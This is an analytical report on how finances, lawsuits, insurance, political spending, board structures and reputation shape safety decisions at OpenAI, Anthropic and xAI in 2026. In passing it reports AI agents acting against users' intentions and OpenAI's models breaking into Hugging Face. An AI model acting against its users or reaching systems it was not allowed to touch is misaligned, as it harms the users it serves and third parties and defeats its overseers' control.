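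Phillips (2026), in *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*, summarises the states' accusation as a "reckless pursuit of profit", which could equally describe a profitable company. Meta faced similar claims over Facebook and Instagram while earning large profits, and in August 2026 it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The suits are therefore poor evidence that losses in particular cause the alleged behaviour.

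Meta's cases give a rough idea of what OpenAI might have to pay. The new suits follow the model of New Mexico's case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that this approach won $942 million. If each of the eight states suing OpenAI won as much, the company would owe $7.5 billion. If each instead received the average state's share of Meta's $18 billion settlement, it would owe about $2.9 billion. These sums are between 3% and 14% of estimates of OpenAI's cash at the end of 2026. More states could join; 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

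The states' argument gives AI developers an unintended incentive to promise and disclose less. As evidence that OpenAI only pretended to be safe, the states cite its pledge of computing power for safety research, which they say it did not fulfil, and its own disclosures about the Hugging Face incident. Consumer-protection law penalises the gap between what a company promises and what it does. A developer can close that gap by adding safeguards, but saying less costs less.

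### Safeguards that followed lawsuits

OpenAI introduced several protections for teenagers after the Raine suit, but it was under other pressure at the same time.

| Safeguard | Earlier legal action | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine suit, a month before | An inquiry into chatbots by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a Senate hearing |
| Age prediction, announced September 2025 and launched January 2026 | The Raine suit | A new California law on companion chatbots |
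| ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Florida's suit in June | Meta's settlement the same month |

OpenAI announced its plan for parental controls on the day the Raines sued, so it had probably started work on them earlier. The suit and the publicity around it may still have brought the launch forward. Age prediction took several months longer and might have come anyway, because lawmakers and the FTC were asking how chatbots treat children. The suits seem to have sped up safeguards that OpenAI would probably have introduced eventually in some form.

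Legal action clearly led to new safeguards at Meta, because the settlement requires stronger protections for children. Levy reports that Meta then urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI responded to the states similarly, calling for policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". Both companies would prefer rules that also bind their rivals. This suggests that competition is the obstacle to safeguards, whatever a company's finances.

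These protections are also fairly cheap. OpenAI says teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, so limiting what they see probably costs it little revenue. Lawsuits have so far pushed developers mainly towards safeguards against harms that a family or a prosecutor can already document. None of the suits seeks damages for an AI catastrophe, because no one has yet been the victim of one. The states do complain about AI agents that act against users' intentions, and Iowa makes a separate claim over how OpenAI tested its agents.

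### Legal costs compared with revenue and safety spending

Developers mostly do not disclose their total legal spending. OpenAI's accounts list $1.57 billion in administrative costs for 2025, or 12% of its revenue. This is a rough upper limit on its lawyers' fees, because companies normally record those fees under administration, along with other costs such as finance staff and offices.

Anthropic's settlement equals about eight days of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and is roughly twice the $700 million that its safety compute may have cost in the first nine months of the year. This ratio doesn't show how Anthropic weighs legal defence against safety, because the settlement pays for conduct in 2021 and 2022 and is spread over several years, while the safety figure is a rough estimate that leaves out researchers' pay. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could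 be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance covered part of the settlement.

Anthropic's filing also discloses a demand for information from the FTC, rising costs for the insurance that protects its directors and officers, and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal losses, usually a customer's. Without a cap, Anthropic cannot know how much it might owe. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes the filing's statement that courts have not settled how copyright law applies to training AI models.

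Money spent on lawyers can also protect a safeguard. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and a district court largely sided with it in August 2026, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. An accountant would record the spending as a legal cost, although its purpose is to defend a limit on how customers use the model. Anthropic could afford the lawsuit, but a developer about to run out of cash might have accepted the government's terms.

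### Whether each developer could pay $20 billion

In 2025, Trout used each developer's assets and ability to raise more money to assess whether it could pay an unexpected judgment of $20 billion. That is roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. The largest policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, are worth a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. Repeating the test with later figures gives a different answer for the two largest standalone developers.

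| Developer | Trout's assessment in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet and Meta | Could pay | Could pay |
| Anthropic | Probably could not, unless investors provided more money | Could pay from about $247 billion |
| OpenAI | Uncertain, and dependent on investors' reaction | Could pay from an estimated $52 billion to $113 billion |
| xAI | More able to pay than other startups, because of Musk's wealth | Could pay if its parent, SpaceX, provided the money |
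| Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably could not | Probably still could not |

Meta's $18 billion settlement with the states was almost a real-life version of the test. Google's plan to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions, also shows Alphabet's capacity to raise money.

Anthropic has changed the most since Trout wrote, when its annualized revenue was about $2 billion and its valuation about $60 billion. It has since raised $65 billion in a single funding round, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), and even more by selling shares to the public. If its revenue stopped growing, a $20 billion judgment would make it run out of money three or four months sooner, but still in 2030.

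OpenAI could pay too, but the judgment would disrupt its plans more. It would equal half a year of OpenAI's expected cash burn in 2027. On the lower estimate of its cash, its runway would fall from 1.3 years to about 10 months. The judgment would also cancel out the $20 billion that OpenAI is trying to raise in its latest round. Trout worried that such a judgment might frighten investors into selling, which could bankrupt a company that looked able to pay. The main danger of a large judgment for OpenAI is therefore its effect on the next funding round.

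xAI's position depends on the law as well as on money. A parent company is generally not liable for its subsidiary's debts, so victims might be unable to reach SpaceX's assets unless SpaceX itself was at fault. The same rule could protect Alphabet from some claims against a subsidiary.

The test also assumes that victims are paid first. If a judgment bankrupted Anthropic, its compute suppliers could claim hundreds of billions of dollars under contracts it cannot cancel. Victims owed $20 billion might recover only a small share of its remaining assets.

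### What insurers will not cover

Developers' existing insurance probably covers most of the small claims they face now. Trout describes three relevant kinds of policy:

- Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay if an AI agent gives false information or writes faulty code.
- General liability insurance may pay if a physical product that contains the AI injures someone or damages property.
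- Cyber insurance occasionally pays if an agent creates a security flaw or makes a data breach worse.

Few of these policies mention AI. An insurer could argue that it never meant to cover such losses, although courts tend to resolve unclear wording in the customer's favour. Insurers call this exposure "silent AI", after the "silent cyber" losses that surprised them in the 2010s, and they have begun to rule it out explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

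Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Policies almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payment for any single error, however many people sue over it. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach, and its insurer pays $5 million in total. If an insurer successfully argued that the death claims against OpenAI all arose from one design decision, it might have to pay no more than the limit for a single claim.

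Insurers may be unable to cover the worst cases even if they want to. Anthropic warns in its filing that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". By Trout's figures, US property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion in combined surplus funds to cover all their risks.

Exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A developer that must pay for small accidents itself has more reason to prevent them, but it loses the inspections and price signals that a good insurer would provide. Insurance against catastrophes is largely missing, so developers don't face the risk-based premium that made testing the better choice in the earlier launch-or-test example.

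### Political spending

Developers and their backers also spend money to influence AI regulation. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC in the 2026 midterm elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing and aimed to discourage AI regulation. It supported overriding state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard to replace them.

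| Who provided the money | Kind of donor | What it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Developer | Public First, which favours AI safety rules ($20 million in February 2026) |
| Meta | Developer | Its own super PAC, for state candidates friendly to the AI industry (tens of millions of dollars) |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | Officer | Leading the Future, though he withdrew a $25 million donation |
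| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Investor | Leading the Future |
| Ron Conway, a technology investor | Investor | Leading the Future, which he reportedly regrets |
| Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff | Committees that favour AI safety |

Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October 2026 and had just over $20 million left. Together, those sums are less than half of the committee's announced backing, so some of the pledged money may never have arrived. The committee received no new donations in the third quarter. It spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also supports strict federal regulation of AI companies.

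Its opponents were also raising money. Public First gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California politician who has long promoted AI safety laws. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, and Guardrails Alliance spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. Hashim and Irwin are not neutral observers, since their publication's reporting helped turn OpenAI's staff against Brockman's donations.

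Brockman donated his own money, so his donations did not reduce what OpenAI could spend on safety. They still had some connection to the company. Much of his fortune is in OpenAI shares, which might gain value under lighter rules, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, helped found Leading the Future. Staff evidently saw a connection, because their protests led Brockman to withdraw the $25 million. Developers may find it harder to ignore researchers than voters because skilled researchers are scarce and developers depend on them.

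Election spending is so small that a developer's losses do not restrict it. By mid-October, Leading the Future had spent a total equal to about six hours of OpenAI's revenue. Companies also lobby officials directly. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying and Meta spent about $26 million, according to federal disclosures. Losses also do not explain which side a donor takes. Meta is highly profitable and spent money to support candidates friendly to the industry, while Anthropic gave $20 million to the other side before it had reported a profitable quarter. Anthropic's critics say it supports regulation because strict rules would burden smaller rivals. If they are right, its motive is competition rather than a shortage of money.

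## Who controls the companies and what they owe investors

Managers decide most launches, but a company's directors can overrule them. Whoever appoints the directors can also replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so the same statute sets out what their directors owe investors, but the two companies differ in who appoints those directors.

### What directors must balance

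Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must try to maximise its long-term value for stockholders, and may look after other people only as a means to that end. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors of those companies to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated public benefit. It does not set how much weight each should get. A board could hold back a model for three months because of a small risk of catastrophe, or release it because investors wanted the revenue. Either choice would be lawful if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

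An ordinary company's directors could often defend the same delay by arguing that an accident would cost stockholders more in the long run. Public benefit status matters most when that argument fails, for example because a precaution mainly protects outsiders who could never collect full damages.

Only stockholders can enforce the duty to balance. Under it, directors owe no duty to the people their company affects or to the public that is supposed to benefit. A family harmed by a chatbot can sue over the injury, but not on the ground that the directors gave safety too little weight. Without this limit, someone could challenge almost any decision by a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the limit leaves enforcement to the people with the most to gain from growth.

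Even stockholders in an unlisted company can sue only if they together own at least 2% of its shares, which is $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. In a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough, so Anthropic's listing cut the stake needed from about $30 billion to $2 million. A stockholder who wants faster growth can sue as easily as one who wants more testing, and the directors' wide discretion makes either suit hard to win.

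The company must also report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. It chooses how to measure that benefit, and the statute does not require it to publish the report or have an outsider check it.

In July 2026, a Delaware court ruled for the first time on how these duties apply when control of a company changes hands. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, by the lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), describes the case. MPower Financing, a student-loan company with public benefit status, was about to breach a debt condition requiring it to hold a minimum amount of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted new funding from two existing lenders, which raised their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued. The court dismissed the case and held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not pursue the highest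 price for stockholders above all else.

The ruling would help a board that turned down a rich buyer for the sake of its mission. But MPower's directors, who had this freedom under a legal duty to balance interests, still handed control to the lenders because the company was short of cash.

### OpenAI's path from charity to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no stockholders. Its backers announced $1 billion in pledges, but it collected only about $130 million in donations, far too little to buy the computing power it wanted. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion within months.

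The cap limited investors' payouts and also their incentive to seek growth. An investor who has reached the cap gains nothing from further growth, so has no financial reason to accept more risk for it.

OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reversed its decision. The directors had the legal right to dismiss their chief executive and did not answer to investors. But they could not run the company without its staff, many of whom were about to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but it could offer the staff jobs and computing power.

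Fortune compares this structure with that of Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker whose independent board could act against the wishes of its owner, Unilever. Several US states sold almost $1 billion of pension-fund holdings in response to one dispute. The legal scholar Jesse Fried called the structure "an ill-considered arrangement" because such a board can do great damage to the owners, who cannot easily remove it. This criticism is fair when a bad decision mostly harms the owners, but it is weaker for AI catastrophes, which would mostly harm people who own no shares.

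OpenAI's investors pressed for a simpler structure as they put in more money. In October 2024 they invested $6.6 billion and could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control, saying that investors needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Half of SoftBank's investment depended on OpenAI restructuring sooner, by the end of 2025.

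Former employees, charities and Elon Musk opposed the proposal, and Musk offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI in February 2025. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more power to stop it, because states supervise charities and the nonprofit's control of OpenAI was a charitable asset. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control.

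OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. It turned the business into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft.

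OpenAI's need for capital changed who receives its profits more than who appoints its directors. Investors now gain from every further rise in the company's value, so they have more reason to want growth, but they did not get control of the board.

The two attorneys general attached conditions before they let the restructuring proceed:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
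- On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but cannot be one of its directors.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

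On paper, the Safety and Security Committee is the strongest check at any of the three companies considered here, because it can stop a launch without first replacing anyone. The rule that directors must ignore stockholders' returns on safety questions also goes further than Delaware's ordinary duty to balance those returns against other interests. But most launch decisions involve both safety and money, so someone has to decide which rule applies.

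The committee's independence is less certain. When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter was also a director of the company. A delay that hurt OpenAI's valuation would shrink the Foundation's wealth. The attorneys general can act for the public, which has no right to sue under the public benefit statute, but they are only a partial check because they have to learn of a problem first.

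### Anthropic's founders and its Trust

Anthropic's founders made it a public benefit corporation from the start, so it did not have to convert a charity or strike a similar bargain with state officials. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance profit against its public purpose, which the legal form alone does not ensure. When it raised money in 2023, it created a special class of stock for a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company. It added a class for its founders when it listed. Its *Form S-1* (2026) describes five classes of stock that divide ownership and control.

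| Class | Main holders | Voting power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
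| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' control does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven founders holds about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly 10% of the company. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of general votes. Selling more stock to the public does not dilute their voting share either. Anthropic warns Class A investors that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

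The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' extra votes were meant to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. But Lichtenberg explains that if a majority of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the split among Class A votes, which would leave the decision to other shareholders. The share also lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

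The Trust has a different kind of power. It has five seats, and its trustees choose their own successors. In late October 2026 one seat was vacant, and the others were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

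The trustees cannot veto a model. The filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management, so they act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Before the listing, they also had a right to advance warning of some major steps. One example, from a pseudonymous analysis of the company's charter, is Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A warning helps only if it leaves the trustees enough time to persuade the board or replace directors.

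The Trust had not always used its power to choose directors. According to loops, in early October 2026 it was entitled to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors but had left one of its four seats empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by stockholders, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a launch that the other three supported, Amodei could normally have approved it. Filling the empty seat would have given the Trust's directors a majority.

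A large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust without its consent. Its designers described this power in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong, and said the required majority would grow over time. A 2024 critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not published the terms or shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

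Since the listing, the people who can overrule the Trust are mostly insiders. Mowshowitz interprets the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule it together. This protects the Trust from Amazon, Google and public investors, but not from the managers it is supposed to oversee. Employees might defend the mission, as OpenAI's staff did when they protested against political donations. But employees also own shares that gain from growth, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against the board.

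There is a good argument for some way to overrule the trustees, because nobody elects them and they could make a serious mistake. But the override makes the Trust weakest when the founders and staff agree to take a profitable risk. The Trust is more useful against an outside investor, or when the founders disagree.

Anthropic has also planned for its founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board would split into three groups, each serving three-year terms, once the founders' special share was gone. Outsiders would need several years to replace the whole board. By then the Trust would be the most powerful body at Anthropic, so the choice of trustees matters more in the long run than for the next few launches.

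### Lower profits and a joint slowdown

Anthropic tells investors that it does not fully maximise profits, according to Mowshowitz. That warning gives the directors some protection if they delay a model and stockholders complain. It does not commit them to any particular delay, and a company can describe almost any unprofitable decision as serving its mission.

The same filing gives investors a reason to expect rapid development. In Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic therefore wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry.

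This is consistent with what Amodei has proposed in public. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, with support from Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In November, Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

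- Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators.
- The government could block dangerous training.
- Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic can pay for the evaluators and withstand the wait more easily than a small competitor. But a sincere company would also ask for a common rule if it expected to lose customers by slowing down alone. Competitors who agreed privately to hold back their products could also break antitrust law, which is another reason to seek legislation.

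The proposed wait would directly affect Anthropic's plan to use AI to build better AI. But if every developer waited, Anthropic could keep its position relative to competitors, so its owners would lose much less than if Anthropic waited alone.

A rule that applies to every developer helps less if a developer is short of cash. Suppose a 90-day wait delayed OpenAI's whole growth plan by 90 days. If the plan has revenue tripling in a year, revenue would be about 24% below plan, so OpenAI would take in about $25 billion less in 2027 and burn $65 billion instead of $40 billion. On the lower estimate of its cash, its money would last less than ten months instead of 1.3 years. The real loss would probably be much smaller, because OpenAI could sell its new model during the wait. But developers must pay for compute even when every rival has slowed down, so a joint slowdown might also require longer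 payment terms or patient funding.

### xAI's change of status

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status without announcing it, CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, alleging that it had abandoned its own public mission.

xAI raised $6 billion later that month. Investors may have preferred an ordinary company, but the timing alone cannot show that they asked for the change. Anthropic has raised far more as a public benefit corporation, so the status is evidently no bar to raising money.

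Delaware makes it fairly easy for a company to give up public benefit corporation status. Since 2020, this has required only board approval and a simple majority of votes, unless the company's charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' share could supply that majority, but a board mostly chosen by the Trust would have to agree first.

SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, is an ordinary company, and Musk controls most of its votes. Its directors can pay for safety work at xAI if they believe this serves SpaceX's stockholders in the long run. Musk could also order a costly delay without much fear of losing control. But xAI has less formal protection than OpenAI or Anthropic against a risky decision by the person in charge.

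| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Musk, through SpaceX |
| Separate body that can halt a release directly | Foundation's safety committee | None | None |
| Main limit on the safety body | Its directors overlap with the company's | Founders and employees can overrule it | No such body |
| State officials with special oversight | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | None | None |

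### Whether a listing helps or harms

Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), while Dina puts the figure at more than $100 billion. If the lower figure is right, Anthropic had about $228 billion available after the sale, not $247 billion. It had even less if the $81.3 billion includes shares sold by existing holders, who keep the proceeds. With either figure, Anthropic could still afford a few months' delay.

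Public investors have too few votes to force faster growth, but they can sell their shares. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reports that the shares opened at $111.50, above the $83 offer price, and that Anthropic was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion. By early December its value had fallen by at least 30%, to $1.4 trillion. A falling price makes stock pay less attractive to staff and new shares a more expensive way to fund compute commitments, and special voting rights don't prevent either problem.

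Research on other companies supports the worry about short-term targets. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for a 2005 article, "The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting". About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. In 2015 Shai Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list but withdrew. Stock market swings just after filing affected whether companies went ahead, and Bernstein used these swings to separate the effect of listing from the quality of the companies. Listing made companies' research less novel and led skilled inventors to leave. Research into rare catastrophes is also discretionary spending and relies on a small number of skilled people, though neither study measured safety work at AI developers.

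A listing can also relieve the pressure of repeated funding rounds. Anthropic raised enough in one sale that it may not need another for years. Instead of an occasional threat to its funding, it now faces smaller but more constant pressure from its share price. A company with large annual losses, such as OpenAI, could also benefit from this change if its listing raised enough money.

Investors do not seem to insist on control either. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US had more than one class of stock, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Insulating founders may not be the cause, because the most promising companies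 can demand the most control. Still, this suggests that a developer investors are eager to back can keep them out of safety decisions and still raise money.

The best argument for listing is disclosure. Anthropic disclosed its losses, compute contracts and founders' powers in a filing for which investors can hold it liable. OpenAI's investors, by contrast, had to adjust to a $20 billion difference in its annualized revenue that came out through the press. Regular accounts also show outsiders when a developer is running short of cash, which they need to know to test whether its safeguards weaken then.

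Disclosure rules produce much less information about safety, because they cover what matters to investors, and a precaution that protects only outsiders may not affect the share price. Listed companies with a controlling owner can avoid some rules on independent oversight. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The company's separate safety and risk committee has two members, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell, and the Trust appears to have appointed both.

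Anthropic's listing has already improved disclosure, but it is too early to judge the effect of quarterly targets because the company has been listed for less than a month. Disclosure would improve further if listed developers had to report the compute they use for safety and any changes to planned testing alongside their accounts, as Dean and Larsen propose for compute. A company that cut testing to meet a sales target would then have to disclose the cut or risk liability for hiding it.

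## Reputation with customers, investors and governments

If a reputation for safety brings customers, cheaper funding or friendlier officials, a developer may keep a costly safeguard even when no court or director requires it. A company that depends on outsiders' confidence would then have a strong reason to be careful. In 2026, customers, investors and the US government each had chances to reward or punish developers for their conduct, and their reactions depended heavily on whom it affected.

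### Business customers

Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to the research firm PitchBook (2026). By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Rijo also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.

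These buyers value Claude, but the figures do not show that they value its safety. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses, and Landymore points to its coding tools. A company with the same products and a worse reputation might have sold as much.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, yet revenue grew by nearly half at both OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter. This is only a rough test of whether business buyers punish such incidents, but any penalty was too small to see in total revenue. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slowdown mainly to the quality of its models, saying that customers disliked several of them and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI might have grown even faster without the break-in, and large customers with long contracts cannot leave at once.

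Customers also seem to have ignored Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. If the promise had been an important selling point, sales should have suffered, but they more than doubled in the next quarter.

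A likely explanation, from Trout, is that markets discipline product accidents better than other accidents. A product accident harms the people who buy or use the product, so they will pay to avoid it. A bank that uses an AI agent has good reason to care whether the agent invents figures. The Hugging Face break-in harmed another company but left the product just as useful to the bank.

### Consumers and the Pentagon contract

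Consumers reacted more visibly when OpenAI took a Pentagon contract in February 2026. Anthropic had lost the work by refusing to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Within days, Claude replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*). US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as on the previous day, and one-star reviews rose by 775%, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Department of Defense Partnership Backfires*. Downloads fell by 13%.

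The boycott probably mattered less than these percentages suggest. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* notes that ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily users on mobile devices. Claude had also made most of its climb in the rankings before the dispute came to a head, perhaps with help from Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials, though the last 20 places are the hardest to gain. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026) puts it 124th on January 28 and just outside the top 20 on February 22.

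A developer can keep its reputation for safety after dropping a safeguard, even one that matters more for catastrophic risk than the safeguard it was praised for keeping. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in the same month that it weakened its own safety policy. The refusal was easy to understand and set the company against a well-known opponent, while the policy change concerned conditions for training future models, which few app users would ever read.

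### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on February 9, 2026. Sam Altman had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". The first test covered logged-in US adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers and that advertisers would not see conversations. The company kept ads off its more expensive plans, where cancellations would have reduced revenue more.

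Many users objected, and TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT is done’* takes its headline from one user's Reddit post. In an Ipsos survey that month, 63% of US adults said ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. But the survey asked about AI search in general, and people who trust a product less may still use it.

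By August, OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue had reached $1 billion. Its total revenue kept growing quickly, so the anger did not visibly hurt sales. The advertisements did little for its finances, since $1 billion is about 2% of both its annualized revenue and the cash it expects to burn in 2026.

Altman had called advertising a "last resort", so OpenAI's adoption of it is one of the clearer cases of a need for revenue overcoming a stated reluctance. It is only indirect evidence about safeguards, because a chatbot can carry advertisements without becoming more dangerous. The risk is that OpenAI will later earn more by keeping people talking, as social networks do, and will have learned that users keep using the product even when they complain.

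### What investors pay for

OpenAI is trying to sell shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 11% below Anthropic's market value of $1.4 trillion in early December. Dina quotes an investor in both companies who thinks the gap should be wider: "They do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another."

Investors might value OpenAI less than Anthropic because it sells less, because it loses more or because they distrust its conduct. The two companies count revenue differently, so a fair comparison of sales has to use one method for both. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion by its own method and $70 billion by Anthropic's. At the same ratio, its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion would be roughly $14 billion by Anthropic's method.

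| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Third-quarter revenue, by Anthropic's method | about $14 billion | $17 billion |
| Valuation divided by a year's revenue at that rate | 22 | 21 |
| Third-quarter operating loss, with stock pay | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |

The difference in sales is enough to explain the whole gap in valuation. OpenAI's losses should lower its price further, because new investors have to fund them, but the table shows no discount for losses or for conduct. Hopes of faster growth may offset both. The comparison is favorable to OpenAI, because $1.25 trillion is the valuation it is seeking in a round that has not yet closed. Even at 20% below Anthropic's valuation, OpenAI would still be valued at about 20 times its sales.

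OpenAI's difficulty in closing the round also looks mainly financial. Investors' known complaints are about its accounts and cash burn, and it lowered its price only when listed AI shares fell, months after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers and faced new lawsuits in October, so we can't rule out from the timing that its conduct had some effect.

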